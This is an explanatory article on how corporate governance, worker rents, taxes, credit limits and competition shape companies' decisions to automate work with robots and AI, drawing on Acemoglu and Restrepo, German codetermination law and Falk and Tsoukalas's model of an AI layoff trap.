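# Corporate governance and labour-displacing automation

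## What is automation, and who in a company decides on it?

Automation is the use of a machine or computer program to do a task that a worker did before. Corporate governance is the set of laws, ownership arrangements and board rules that determine who controls a company and whose interests it must serve. Governance is relevant to automation because companies choose most of the technology that people use at work. Managers decide which machines and software to buy, how quickly to install them and what happens to the people who used to do the work. In some companies, managers answer only to shareholders, while in others workers elect part of the board, or a council that management must consult before changing how they work. Whether these differences affect jobs is an open question. Most of the research covers industrial robots and other capital investment before 2020, and little of it covers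 artificial intelligence (AI).

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation look at tasks instead of whole jobs, because machines rarely take over a whole job at once. An electrician, for example, plans a circuit, pulls cable through walls, strips and connects it, tests it and fills in the safety paperwork. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) base their account of technology and wages on this idea in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. Most tasks need some know-how, which they call expertise, and it earns a good wage only if it is both necessary and scarce. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but a guard learns the work in one to three days and earns about $40,000 a year in the United States, while a controller needs years of classroom training and thousands of hours of apprenticeship and earns about $145,000.

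Automating a task affects workers through three channels, and the British cotton industry went through all of them. The most direct is displacement, the loss of tasks, jobs or earnings for the workers who did the task. Spinning machines let fewer people produce more yarn. The second is higher productivity, which can raise demand for other work. Yarn became cheap, cloth makers wanted more of it, and the industry needed more weavers. That gain ended when machines reached weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century. The third is the creation of new tasks, which eventually raised wages, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. These tasks were in railways, more technical kinds of manufacturing, and clerical and accounting work.

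The balance between these channels determines whether automation raises or lowers a company's wage bill, which equals its value added (sales minus the cost of what it buys in) multiplied by labour's share of that value. If value added is 100 and labour's share is 60 per cent, wages come to 60. If automation then cuts the share to 50 per cent, value added has to grow to 120 to keep wages at 60. If productivity gains raise value added by less than that, the company's workers as a group earn less. New tasks raise labour's share because they put people back into parts of production that machines do not cover.

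Labour's share of value added fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016 in US manufacturing, and from 58 to 52 per cent in the whole economy. Acemoglu and colleagues link the decline to automation, though these totals alone cannot be used to separate its effect from those of trade and other changes in the same decades. New tasks have also had a large effect. In 2018, more than six in ten US workers had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But people who lose work to automation do not necessarily get the new work. After 1980, automation removed mostly production, clerical and administrative jobs, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often require far more schooling.

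### Five kinds of technology, and the difference between pace and direction

"Technology" covers several things that affect workers differently. Acemoglu and colleagues sort them into five kinds, mostly with examples from an electrician's work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Can rise or fall: each worker does more, but prices may drop | Little change |
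| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster version of the same electric tool | Can rise or fall, for the same reason | Little change |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics and ethernet networks require new skills to install | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on oxygen meter lets a medical technician do a test that used to need a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those who did the task before | Unclear |

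In this scheme, only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. A tool that merely makes people faster may leave them worse off if the price of their output falls faster than the quantity rises. The word "augmentation" is best kept for technology that makes workers' work more valuable, either by raising their productivity or by giving them new tasks.

Real products mix the categories, as Acemoglu and colleagues show with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 workers in the United States and median pay of $79,000. One tool, the Automator, uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell its user what to do next, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. Airlines might hire more people to do the work, but they would have no reason to keep paying for skills they no longer need. The Assistant suggests tests and repairs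 based on a trained mechanic's photographs, notes and diagnostic data. It adds to mechanics' tasks by helping them take on rare and complicated faults. But it also levels expertise, because novices can do work that used to belong to veterans. A third tool, Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the new competition would harm few workers.

All three tools keep aircraft or spacecraft in working order. They differ in direction, meaning whether a company chooses technology that replaces workers or technology that augments them. Pace is how fast and how widely companies automate. An airline could bring in the Automator over one year or over fifteen, which would give mechanics time to retire or retrain, and the direction would be the same. A law or an owner might slow a company's automation without changing which kind of tool it buys, or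 change the kind of tool without slowing automation. Researchers who measure only the number of robots cannot tell a change in pace from a change in direction.

People disagree about how much choice companies have over whether AI replaces workers or assists them. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will often work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because an automated system must be nearly flawless, while an adviser can be useful despite making mistakes. This argument weakens as AI systems become more reliable. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a tool will replace workers or assist them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a real system from the electrical company Schneider Electric that drafts maintenance recommendations and reportedly halved the average time engineers spend on a report. They expect it to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but no data yet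 exist on its effect on wages.

### Who decides in an American company and in a German one

The three maintenance tools could all appeal to the same airline, so someone at the airline has to choose. Owners gain from a machine that costs less than the wages it saves, even when part of the saving is a worker rent (pay above what the worker could get elsewhere). Mechanics gain from tools that make their skills more valuable. How much weight each interest gets depends partly on who sits on the board, because the board appoints the top executives and decides major strategy.

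In a typical large US company, shareholders elect the board, and directors are expected to serve shareholders' financial interests, a principle called shareholder primacy. Workers have no legal right to board seats. Unions can bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but their agreements cover only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers. The law also excludes many management decisions from bargaining. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, cites a 1981 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed unions' bargaining rights because of "an employer's need for unencumbered decision-making".

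German law gives workers a part in company decisions at two levels, an arrangement known as codetermination. The upper level is the board. Large German companies have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives and takes part in major decisions. According to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), workers elect one-third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees. Above 2,000 they elect half, but the shareholders hold a tie-breaking vote. Workers have full parity only in the coal, iron and steel industries.

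Worker directors therefore have no veto. They can vote on whatever comes before the board, including a plan to automate a plant, but the shareholder side will win if it votes together. They can also see the company's plans and finances, and argue their case. *Codetermination and power in the workplace* brings together interviews and surveys from several European countries, which suggest that boards with worker directors seldom hold contested votes and that the worker side often defers on strategy. In Finland, fewer than 5 per cent of worker representatives reported any influence over strategic decisions or over production, outsourcing or investment.

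The lower level is the works council, a body that the workers of a single workplace elect. Any workplace with at least five permanent employees who have the vote may have one, but the law does not impose it, and employees have to take the initiative. About 40 per cent of German workers have a works council. Its powers come from the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, and they vary a good deal with the subject:

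- The employer needs the council's agreement on working hours, on devices that monitor workers' behaviour or performance, on bonus rates, and on guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. The two sides must also agree on retraining when the employer changes the work so much that people's skills no longer suffice. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides for them. In companies with more than 20 employees, individual hirings and transfers need consent too, though the council may refuse only on grounds in the Act and a labour court can override it.
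- The employer must consult the council, and may then go ahead without its agreement, on new technical plant, on new working methods (the Act names AI here), on staffing plans, on major changes such as a closure or an entirely new production process, and on every dismissal.
- The employer need only tell the council about the hiring of senior managers. In companies with more than 100 employees, it must also lay investment programmes and plans for rationalisation before a finance committee, whose members the council appoints. The committee may discuss them with management but has no vote on them.

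The Works Constitution Act gives German works councils less power over dismissals than *Codetermination and power in the workplace* describes. The paper credits them with a veto that forces the employer into court. Under the Act, a dismissal without prior consultation is void, and the council may object within a week, for instance because the worker could stay on after reasonable retraining. The employer can still give notice despite an objection, but if the worker then sues, the employer must normally keep that person on until the case ends, which makes the dismissal slower and more expensive.

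In a German factory with 600 employees, managers who want robots to do the welding face several checks. Workers' representatives hold one-third of the seats on the supervisory board, so the other members can outvote them. The finance committee is told about the investment, and the works council must have a chance to comment on the robots and their effect on jobs before management settles its plans. If the change would seriously harm a large part of the workforce, the council can insist on a compensation plan, and the conciliation committee can impose one within limits that protect the company's finances. The council can also insist on a say in retraining, but it cannot stop the purchase. The German rules therefore affect the terms and cost of automation more than the decision to automate. In a US factory without a union, managers could buy the same robots without the agreement of any body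 that represents workers.

### The main kinds of owner

Shareholders also differ, even under the same national law. Large investment funds hold stakes in many listed companies on behalf of savers, often including several that compete with each other, a pattern called common ownership. Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and plan to sell them after some years. Families may keep control of a company for generations and often provide its managers. Foreign owners are mostly multinational companies, which can compare a plant with their plants elsewhere and move work between them. Employee owners hold shares directly, through a trust or in a cooperative, so they may both profit from a machine and lose tasks to it.

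### AI use and layoffs in late 2026

A quarter of US businesses now use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, against 319,000 extra construction jobs from building data centres. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons employers give for job cuts. Employers attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI from January to November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, according to its figures as reported by the Chinese news site 中财网 (2026) in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*. That was up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025, *Challenger Report*). Yet announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 per cent between the two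 periods, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). These figures count announcements and rely on the companies' own explanations. A company with weak sales may prefer to attribute its cuts to AI, and outsiders cannot easily check.

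## Why might a company automate more than is efficient?

If wages and machine prices both reflect true costs, a company that chooses the cheaper of workers and machines also maximises society's total output. Economists who think companies automate too much therefore have to show that one of the prices is wrong, or that part of the cost falls on people who have no say in the decision.

### Wages above what the worker could earn elsewhere

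Suppose a company pays a worker 30 an hour, the worker could earn 22 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same job for 27. The worker's rent is the difference between the two wages, 8 an hour. If the company buys the machine, it gains 3 an hour and the worker, who moves to the other job, loses 8, so together they are 5 worse off. Total output also falls by 5, because the task now uses machinery worth 27 instead of labour that could have produced 22 elsewhere.

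The result depends on how cheap the machine is:

| Cost of the machine per hour | Company gains | Worker loses | Change in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| 27 | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| 21 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| 15 | 15 | 8 | +7 |

The company profits from all four machines, but only the ones that cost less than 22 raise total output. The machine at 29 is so-so automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity only a little. Some automation of this kind is normal, because a company keeps automating until the next machine would no longer save money, so the last few machines it buys save almost nothing. This would do little harm if the worker could earn 30 elsewhere, but when the wage includes a rent, the worker loses a lot for the same tiny saving.

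Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, mention bargaining, licensing rules, social norms and "efficiency wages" as things that can hold a wage above a worker's outside offer. Companies set efficiency wages above the market rate so that people work hard and stay. The argument also requires that the wage not fall when the machine becomes available. If the worker could offer to work for 26, the company would save 4 instead of the 3 it saves with the machine, the worker would lose 4 instead of 8, and neither would want the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that fully efficient bargaining would remove the problem. A pay cut like this is hard to agree on if a national union contract or a licensing board sets the pay, or if the company needs the high wage to keep people motivated. It is easier if managers and workers negotiate over pay and technology together,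 which is one way control of the company could matter.

Rents may also affect the direction of technology. Acemoglu and colleagues' paper on pro-worker AI argues that tools which add to workers' skills also make those workers harder to replace. Managers in conflict with a union may avoid such tools for that reason, even if they would raise output. The three economists describe this as their informal reading of the AI market and have no measurements of it.

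### Estimates for the United States, 1980–2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure how much American automation was of this kind. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, and estimated what share of each group's tasks machines took over between 1980 and 2016. No survey records this, so they first estimated how much of the fall in labour's share in 49 industries was associated with the spread of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. They then assigned each industry's loss to the groups that had done its routine jobs in 1980. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage scale lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

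When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks, its average wage fell by about 20 per cent relative to other groups, after controls for sex, education and shifts between industries. This figure combines lower demand for the group's labour with the loss of rents. To separate the two, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared people within each group. The lowest earners probably had no rents to lose, so the fall in their wages reflects lower demand alone. For every 10 points of lost tasks, wages fell by about 16 per cent in the lower part of a group and by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top they fell by about as little as at the bottom, perhaps because machines could not do some of the best-paid tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the extra fall in the upper middle as evidence of rent dissipation, the loss of worker rents when automation pushes people out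 of the jobs that paid them. Their central estimate is that the automated jobs paid 35 per cent more than the workers' alternatives, close to the 30 against 22 in the example.

On these estimates, automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, with 42 points due to lower demand for labour and 10 to lost rents. Savings on production costs raised total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by 3 per cent over the 36 years, but lost rents offset 60 to 90 per cent of that gain, leaving between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent. US productivity rose by 30 per cent in the same period, so nearly all of the growth came from other sources.

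The range of 60 to 90 per cent depends mainly on two numbers. Let *r* be the rent in the automated jobs, as a fraction of the outside wage, and let *s* be the fraction of the labour cost that the machine saves. If we ignore knock-on effects between groups, the net gain per displaced worker, as a fraction of the outside wage, is

(1 + *r*) × *s* − *r*

With *r* at 0.35 and *s* at 0.30, the saving is 0.405 and the lost rent is 0.35, so the loss offsets 86 per cent of the saving. With *r* at 0.20, it offsets 56 per cent. With *r* at 0.50, the loss exceeds the saving, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's full calculation automation then lowers productivity by 0.47 per cent.

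Acemoglu and Restrepo take their assumed saving of 30 per cent from research on industrial robots and apply it to software and other machinery because they lack separate data. If the true saving was 50 per cent, lost rents would offset only about half of it. If an AI system did a task for a fifth of the wage, lost rents would offset about a third of the gain. The loss to workers would still be large, but this would be far from so-so automation.

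In *Study*, an MIT News article, Dizikes (2026) quotes Acemoglu on the difference between profit and efficiency: "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." The estimates are averages, so they do not imply that most machines lowered both. They are consistent with some very good automation alongside a good deal that should not have happened.

### Could the rents be unmeasured skill?

The calculation assumes that high wages are rents. A welder who earns more than other men of the same age and schooling may be a better welder. If so, he could earn 30 elsewhere too, and replacing him with a machine that costs 27 would be efficient.

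Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their estimate of the rents in automated jobs in several ways. They measured rents by how much pay people lose when they lose a job and find another, which lowered the estimate to 20 per cent. This method compares the same person before and after, so an ability that people take with them cannot explain the drop in pay. They also looked at quitting, since people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. Automation moved workers into jobs that people quit more often, and converting these quit rates into wages gave rents of 28 and 45 per cent. The automated jobs might also have paid well because they were unpleasant. Adjusting wages for job quality, as workers reported it in a 1977 survey, lowered the estimate based on wages within groups from 37 to 28 per cent.

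I find these checks fairly convincing that rents exist, and less convincing about their size.

Comparing the same people's pay before and after a job loss is the best guard against unmeasured skill, and it gives one of the lowest figures. If skill explains much of the wage gap, the lower end of the range is therefore the better estimate, with lost rents offsetting about 60 per cent of the productivity gain. Some of the lost pay may also reflect skills that were useful only at the old company, but that would not make the machine efficient, because the worker could still produce only 22 elsewhere. A harder problem is that the wage comparisons follow groups rather than individuals. As college education spread between 1980 and 2016, the mix of Americans without a degree changed. The controls for education remove the average effect of this change, but not any extra effect in the groups most exposed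 to automation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's data end in 2016 and cover robots, machinery and conventional software. They found similar rates of rent loss among workers with and without a college education, so there is some reason to expect the same mechanism when AI automates office and professional work. They also found weaker evidence that the effect faded over time, as companies ran out of high-rent tasks to automate.

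### Taxes on labour and on machines

Taxes can make a company automate too much even if no worker earns a rent. Suppose a worker would do a task for 20 an hour in take-home pay. With a tax of 25.5 per cent on labour, the company has to pay about 27. A machine uses up resources worth 23 and costs 24 with tax. The company saves 3 by buying it, but the government collects 1 instead of 7. The worker was only just willing to do the job and loses almost nothing, so society is 3 worse off. A cooperative whose members voted on the purchase would have the same reason to buy, since it would face the same prices and the loss would fall on the public budget.

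*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective tax rate on labour was about 25.5 per cent, including income tax, payroll tax and an allowance for benefits that workers value at less than they cost. It estimates that the effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax law.

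More generous depreciation allowances account for about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s. A company can deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profit, and the deduction is worth more the sooner it comes. Under a simple ten-year schedule, the company deducts 5 per cent of the price in the first year and 10 per cent in each of the next nine. Under full expensing, it deducts the whole price at once. The government then in effect pays the same share of the machine's cost as it later takes of the profits, so the corporate tax no longer discourages the purchase. A company that borrows to buy the machine can also deduct the interest, which can turn the tax into a small subsidy.

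The immediate deduction for equipment shrank after 2022, and in 2025 companies could deduct only 40 per cent of the price at once. Congress then restored the full deduction in the tax act of July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) treats it as permanent. The full deduction had earlier brought the tax rate on equipment down to about 5 per cent. The act also lowered the tax on labour somewhat, by making the 2017 cuts in personal income tax permanent and raising the standard deduction. But most workers' labour is taxed more through the payroll tax, at 15.3 per cent, than through income tax. The tax rate on labour is probably still about 20 percentage points higher than the rate on equipment. Companies that rent AI as a service deduct the fee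 as they would a wage, so they benefit from the allowance only indirectly, through the owners of the servers.

The 2020 study measures bias against the pair of tax rates that would raise the same revenue with the least loss of welfare, so a gap between the rates on labour and capital is not in itself a bias. On this view, a government should tax more lightly whatever shrinks more when taxed, but the study estimates that savers and workers respond to taxes about equally. Labour should then have the lower rate, because obstacles in the labour market already hold employment down. The study's best rates are 18 per cent for labour and 27 per cent for capital. Moving to them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4 per cent, though the gain in welfare would equal only 0.38 per cent of consumption.

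The conclusion depends heavily on how strongly savers respond to the return on capital. Many theoretical models assume that the long-run supply of capital responds without limit to its return, which makes a tax on capital much more damaging. Acemoglu and colleagues rely on studies of wealth taxes that found a much weaker response, and their result still holds if the response is about 50% stronger than they assume.

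Critics dispute both the measurements and the theory. ITIF (2020), a US think tank that works on technology policy, disputed the relative tax rates in a related MIT report and argued that higher taxes on machinery would reduce wage growth. The Tax Foundation, another think tank, says the argument about cashiers displaced by self-checkout machines leaves out what they go on to produce in other jobs. This is a fair point if they find those jobs quickly and at similar pay.

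There is also evidence that tax breaks for equipment create jobs. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared US counties that benefited a lot from accelerated depreciation with counties that benefited little. Employment grew 2 per cent more in the first group, investment grew 3.3 per cent more, and wages did not change. When equipment is cheaper, companies also buy better machines for tasks that machines already do, which can raise demand for workers in the remaining tasks. The comparison cannot show whether the jobs were new to the country or came from other counties, but it suggests that a low tax on equipment is a poor predictor of how much a company will automate.

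### Workers who cannot borrow while they look for new work

The harm to displaced workers also depends on when their losses come. Suppose automation costs a worker 10,000 in each of two years of retraining and brings gains worth 30,000 ten years later. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, those gains are worth about 20,300 today, slightly more than the loss. A worker who has savings or can borrow could accept this trade, but one who has no savings and can't borrow would have to cut spending on rent and food now, and would turn it down.

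*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) models an economy in which displaced workers take time to move to new jobs and can borrow only a limited amount. Companies weigh future profits against present costs but ignore that automation lowers workers' incomes early in the transition, when workers are shortest of cash. They therefore automate faster than a government would choose if it could tax automation but not fully remove the limits on borrowing. This holds even if the government does not care about inequality. Slowing automation raises welfare by 4 per cent in the quantitative version of the model, and important gains remain even with generous social insurance.

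The argument is about how fast companies automate, because slower automation only delays the gains. Under this argument, a company can also reduce the harm itself through severance pay, notice periods and a slower rollout, which give workers income when they need it most. German works councils can insist on compensation plans that have a similar effect.

### The queue for retraining

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models how the speed of AI adoption affects the number of people who lose work at the same time. AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of work at either speed modelled. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years on the slower path, where displacement peaks at 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, and 4.4 years on the faster path, where it peaks at 8.75 per cent. Teachers, training places and counselling can handle only so many people a year, so when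 more people lose work at once, they wait longer for help. Some give up and leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits.

If the system can handle 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, the faster path raises the share of displaced workers who leave for good from 8 to 26 per cent. The 8 per cent is set to match a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers, while the 26 per cent is a result of the model. Nobody knows the true capacity, and if it is half that, the share rises from 24 to 45 per cent.

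Each person in the queue also slows everyone else down. At the peak of the slower path, one more displaced worker costs society 2.5 years of average earnings, of which that worker bears about 1.2 years and other people in the queue bear 1.3. Five years later, the cost to others has fallen to about 0.5 years. A company that fully counted its own employees' losses, for instance because they sat on its board, would still ignore about half of the cost at the peak. It would also have no reason to count the sales that other companies lose when displaced workers spend less.

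### The case that companies automate too little

In Levy Yeyati's model, the faster adoption path raises welfare if full adoption lifts productivity by more than 7.2 per cent, and it raises market output if the gain exceeds 12 per cent. The welfare threshold is lower because people who leave work value some of their free time. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with OECD projections, which imply gains of about 4 per cent in a cautious case and 9 per cent in an optimistic one. The optimistic case would justify the faster path on welfare grounds at every level of retraining capacity in the model, but not on output grounds at the middle level. Doubling retraining capacity lowers the welfare threshold to 3.4 per cent, and the threshold is 3.8 per cent if AI takes over 25 per cent of work instead of 35. Whether AI is spreading too fast therefore depends on how productive it turns out to be,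 and the OECD projections date from 2024.

Companies may also adopt technology too slowly because others share the benefits. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that automation has made once-expensive services cheap for consumers. People with diabetes, for example, can now measure their blood glucose at home, which used to take an expert. In the example with the machine at 27, lower prices would only divide the saving of 3 between the company and its customers. But the first company to adopt a new method also risks failure, and rivals can copy what works. Its profit is then less than the value of trying, so it has too little reason to go first. Most US businesses do not yet use AI, which is consistent with this, but it could also be because the tools do not yet suit their work.

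Worker rents can also hold automation back. Owners may invest less if they expect workers to claim part of the return once the money is spent, a problem known as hold-up. Workers may also resist useful machines. In the earlier example, a machine that costs 15 an hour raises total output by 7, but the worker loses 8 and so has reason to oppose it. Professional groups similarly use licensing to protect their tasks. The American Medical Association, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, has for decades opposed letting nurse practitioners do more of doctors' work, and AI tools that help nurses diagnose patients will probably meet the same resistance.

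Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates cover only one of these forces, the excess automation of high-rent jobs. They leave out machines that companies never bought because they feared a dispute over the proceeds or because workers blocked the purchase. A company could make both mistakes at once, replacing well-paid workers with machines that barely save money while putting off more valuable investments elsewhere.

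## Can competition make all companies automate too much?

People who lose their jobs buy less, and most of what they stop buying came from companies other than the one that laid them off. Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University model this effect in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). They conclude that companies in a competitive industry automate past the point that is best for their own owners, even when every manager foresees this. High wages or a lopsided tax code can lead even a company with no competitors to automate too much, but this problem arises only when there are several companies, and it gets worse as their number grows.

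### From one task to the whole industry

Suppose seven companies compete in an industry. A worker does a task for a wage *w* of $1, and an AI system does it for a cost *c* of 30 cents. The saving per task is

*s* = *w* − *c* = 70 cents

Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, here half. Displaced workers replace a share η of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, here 30 per cent. The sales that the industry loses for each automated task are therefore

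ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* = 0.5 × 0.7 × $1 = 35 cents

The seven companies split the industry's sales equally, so each loses only a seventh of the 35 cents, or 5 cents. The company that automates the task keeps the whole 70-cent saving, while its six rivals lose 30 cents between them.

Automation also gets harder as it spreads, because companies start with the easiest tasks. In the model, the cost of fitting AI into the work rises in proportion to the share of tasks already automated, at a rate *k*. With *k* equal to 1, the next task costs 10 cents to integrate when a company has automated 10 per cent of its tasks, and 50 cents when it has automated half. A company stops when the integration cost has used up the saving minus its own lost sales. With *N* companies, it automates a share of

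(*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* = 0.70 − 0.05 = 65 per cent

A single owner of all seven companies would count the full 35 cents of lost sales and stop at

(*s* − ℓ)/*k* = 0.70 − 0.35 = 35 per cent

This second rate maximises the companies' joint profits, and it is the benchmark for over-automation here. The 30 points between the two rates are costly for both sides:

| Share of tasks automated | Profit per task, compared with no automation | Workers' income per task, including displaced workers |
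|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $1.00 |
| 35% | +6.1 cents | 75.5 cents |
| 65% | +1.6 cents | 54.5 cents |

If only one company stopped at 35 per cent, it would do even worse. Its rivals' layoffs would keep shrinking its sales, and it would give up part of its savings, leaving its profit 2.9 cents per task below the level with no automation. In this model, 65 per cent is each company's best choice whatever the others do, so talking to each other does not help.

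Competition can even lead companies to automate every task when they would do best together by automating none. Suppose AI costs 60 cents a task, displaced workers find no other income, and integration costs nothing. Each automated task then saves the company 40 cents but reduces the industry's sales by 50 cents. The company bears only 7 cents of that loss, so all the companies automate everything, and together they end up 10 cents per task worse off.

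In the main example, a monopolist would choose an automation rate of 35 per cent. With two companies instead of seven, the rate is 52.5 per cent, and with a hundred it is almost 70. The idea that competition compels companies to act this way is much older than the model. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognises it as Marx's account of how rivalry forces companies into choices that make sense for each of them but damage the economy they all depend on.

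### Six remedies

Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies: retraining, a basic income, a tax on profits, worker equity, bargaining and a tax on each automated task. Applied to the example, their formulas give these results, with bargaining in two forms:

| Remedy | Rate companies choose | Rate that maximises joint profits | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Retraining that raises η from 30 to 60 per cent | 67% | 50% | 17 |
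| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive half of profits | 64% | 35% | 29 |
| Severance pay of 20 cents per automated task | 46% | 25% | 21 |
| Agreement among four of the seven companies | 50% (members) | 35% | 15 |
| Tax of 30 cents per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Retraining narrows the gap without slowing automation. If displaced workers recover more of their pay, each automated task reduces the industry's sales by less, so a higher rate of automation does less harm.

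A basic income does not narrow the gap, because everyone receives it whether or not they have lost their job. It raises every company's sales by the same amount, so automating one more task still saves a company 70 cents and costs it 5 cents. If higher sales attract new companies to the industry, the gap grows. Falk and Tsoukalas apply this conclusion only to unconditional payments. Money that goes only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, raises η and narrows the gap. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, accepts their case for an automation tax but disputes their view of basic income.

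A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes a quarter of profits, the company keeps three-quarters of what it earns at every rate of automation, so the most profitable rate doesn't change. This applies to a tax on pure profit, where all costs are deductible. Less generous depreciation rules would make machines more expensive and affect how much the company automates.

### Why worker equity does so little

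Falk and Tsoukalas count employee share ownership, equity grants and codetermination mandates as worker equity, which in the model means that workers receive part of the profits. Workers spend half of that money in the industry, so when sales fall, their profit income falls too, and sales fall again. Automating one more task then costs the company 6.4 cents in lost sales instead of 5, and it stops at 63.6 per cent of its tasks. Even if workers received all the profits, it would automate 61 per cent. Companies would not share profits voluntarily to increase sales, since each dollar they gave away would bring back only about 7 cents.

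The effect is small because workers get income but no say in decisions, so managers in the model still maximise the company's profit and give no weight to the wages their workers lose. Workers who receive half the profits and spend half of that in the industry have exactly the same effect as owners who keep all the profits and spend a quarter of them there. The finding is therefore about spending and has little bearing on who controls the company. Worker directors in Germany have votes but no automatic share of profits, and the model has no equivalent of a vote. It also has no companies that give weight to their workers' lost income, which would choose a different rate of automation.

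### Why bargaining falls short, and whether only a tax can work

Companies could agree to automate less. If four of the seven did so, they would take into account 20 cents of lost sales per task and automate half their tasks. But each member would gain by breaking the agreement, the others could not easily observe its automation rate, and a company that waited would lose customers to those that automated sooner. An agreement among all seven would close the gap if it held. For the same reason, an investor with stakes in every competitor might want less automation than any one company does.

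Workers could instead bargain with their own employer for severance pay. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this narrows the gap but cannot close it unless severance replaces all the spending that displaced workers cut. They treat severance as a cost to owners, which lowers the automation rate that maximises joint profits. With severance of 20 cents per task, that rate falls to 25 per cent, leaving a gap of 21 points.

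For the tax, however, the paper keeps the benchmark at 35 per cent, although a tax also costs owners money unless the government returns it. With the same benchmark, severance of about 32 cents per automated task would also bring companies down to 35 per cent. One version of the paper's abstract says that only a tax can close the gap, which is too strong. The abstract that Ganz quotes omits "only" and places the model in "a transitioning economy".

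The argument about motives is sounder. Workers who bargain with one company have no reason to ask for the 30 cents that its six rivals lose, so they would reach the right sum only by accident. A law could set the sum instead. German compensation plans already make layoffs more expensive for the employer, but works councils negotiate them based on the workers' losses, not other companies' lost sales.

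The tax works because it changes the decision about each additional task. Its rate is the part of the loss that falls on rivals,

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) = 30 cents

With the tax, a company would save 40 cents per automated task instead of 70, lose 5 of those cents through its own lost sales, and stop automating at 35 per cent of tasks. But companies would pay 10.5 cents per task in tax, averaged over all tasks, which is more than the 6.1 cents they would gain from automating at the best rate. Unless the government returned the money, they would be worse off than in the trap and would have good reason to lobby against the tax.

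Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on income support or retraining for displaced workers. That would raise η, so the tax could shrink over time. They also warn that a tax authority would have to measure how much each company automates, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records, and that a country that imposed the tax alone could push automation abroad.

### How much depends on the assumptions

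The example holds wages fixed, but layoffs would probably push them down, making automation less attractive. If the wage fell to 80 cents, companies would automate 46 per cent of tasks, while automating 22 per cent would maximise their joint profits. The gap between these rates shrinks from 30 to 24 percentage points because less money is at stake, but it remains because each company still bears only a seventh of the loss. It would vanish if wages fell to the cost of AI, but that would hardly help workers.

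The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Allowing for such spending barely changes a company's decision to automate, because the company receives only a seventh of it, but it does much more to limit the fall in total sales. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that spending out of AI profits replaces about two-thirds of the income that exposed workers lose, and that wage gains elsewhere replace another fifth. The remaining shortfall would be 0.04 per cent of GDP if AI profits came to 10 per cent of GDP. These estimates come from a calibrated model, not from measurements, but they suggest that a general collapse in demand is unlikely at this scale.

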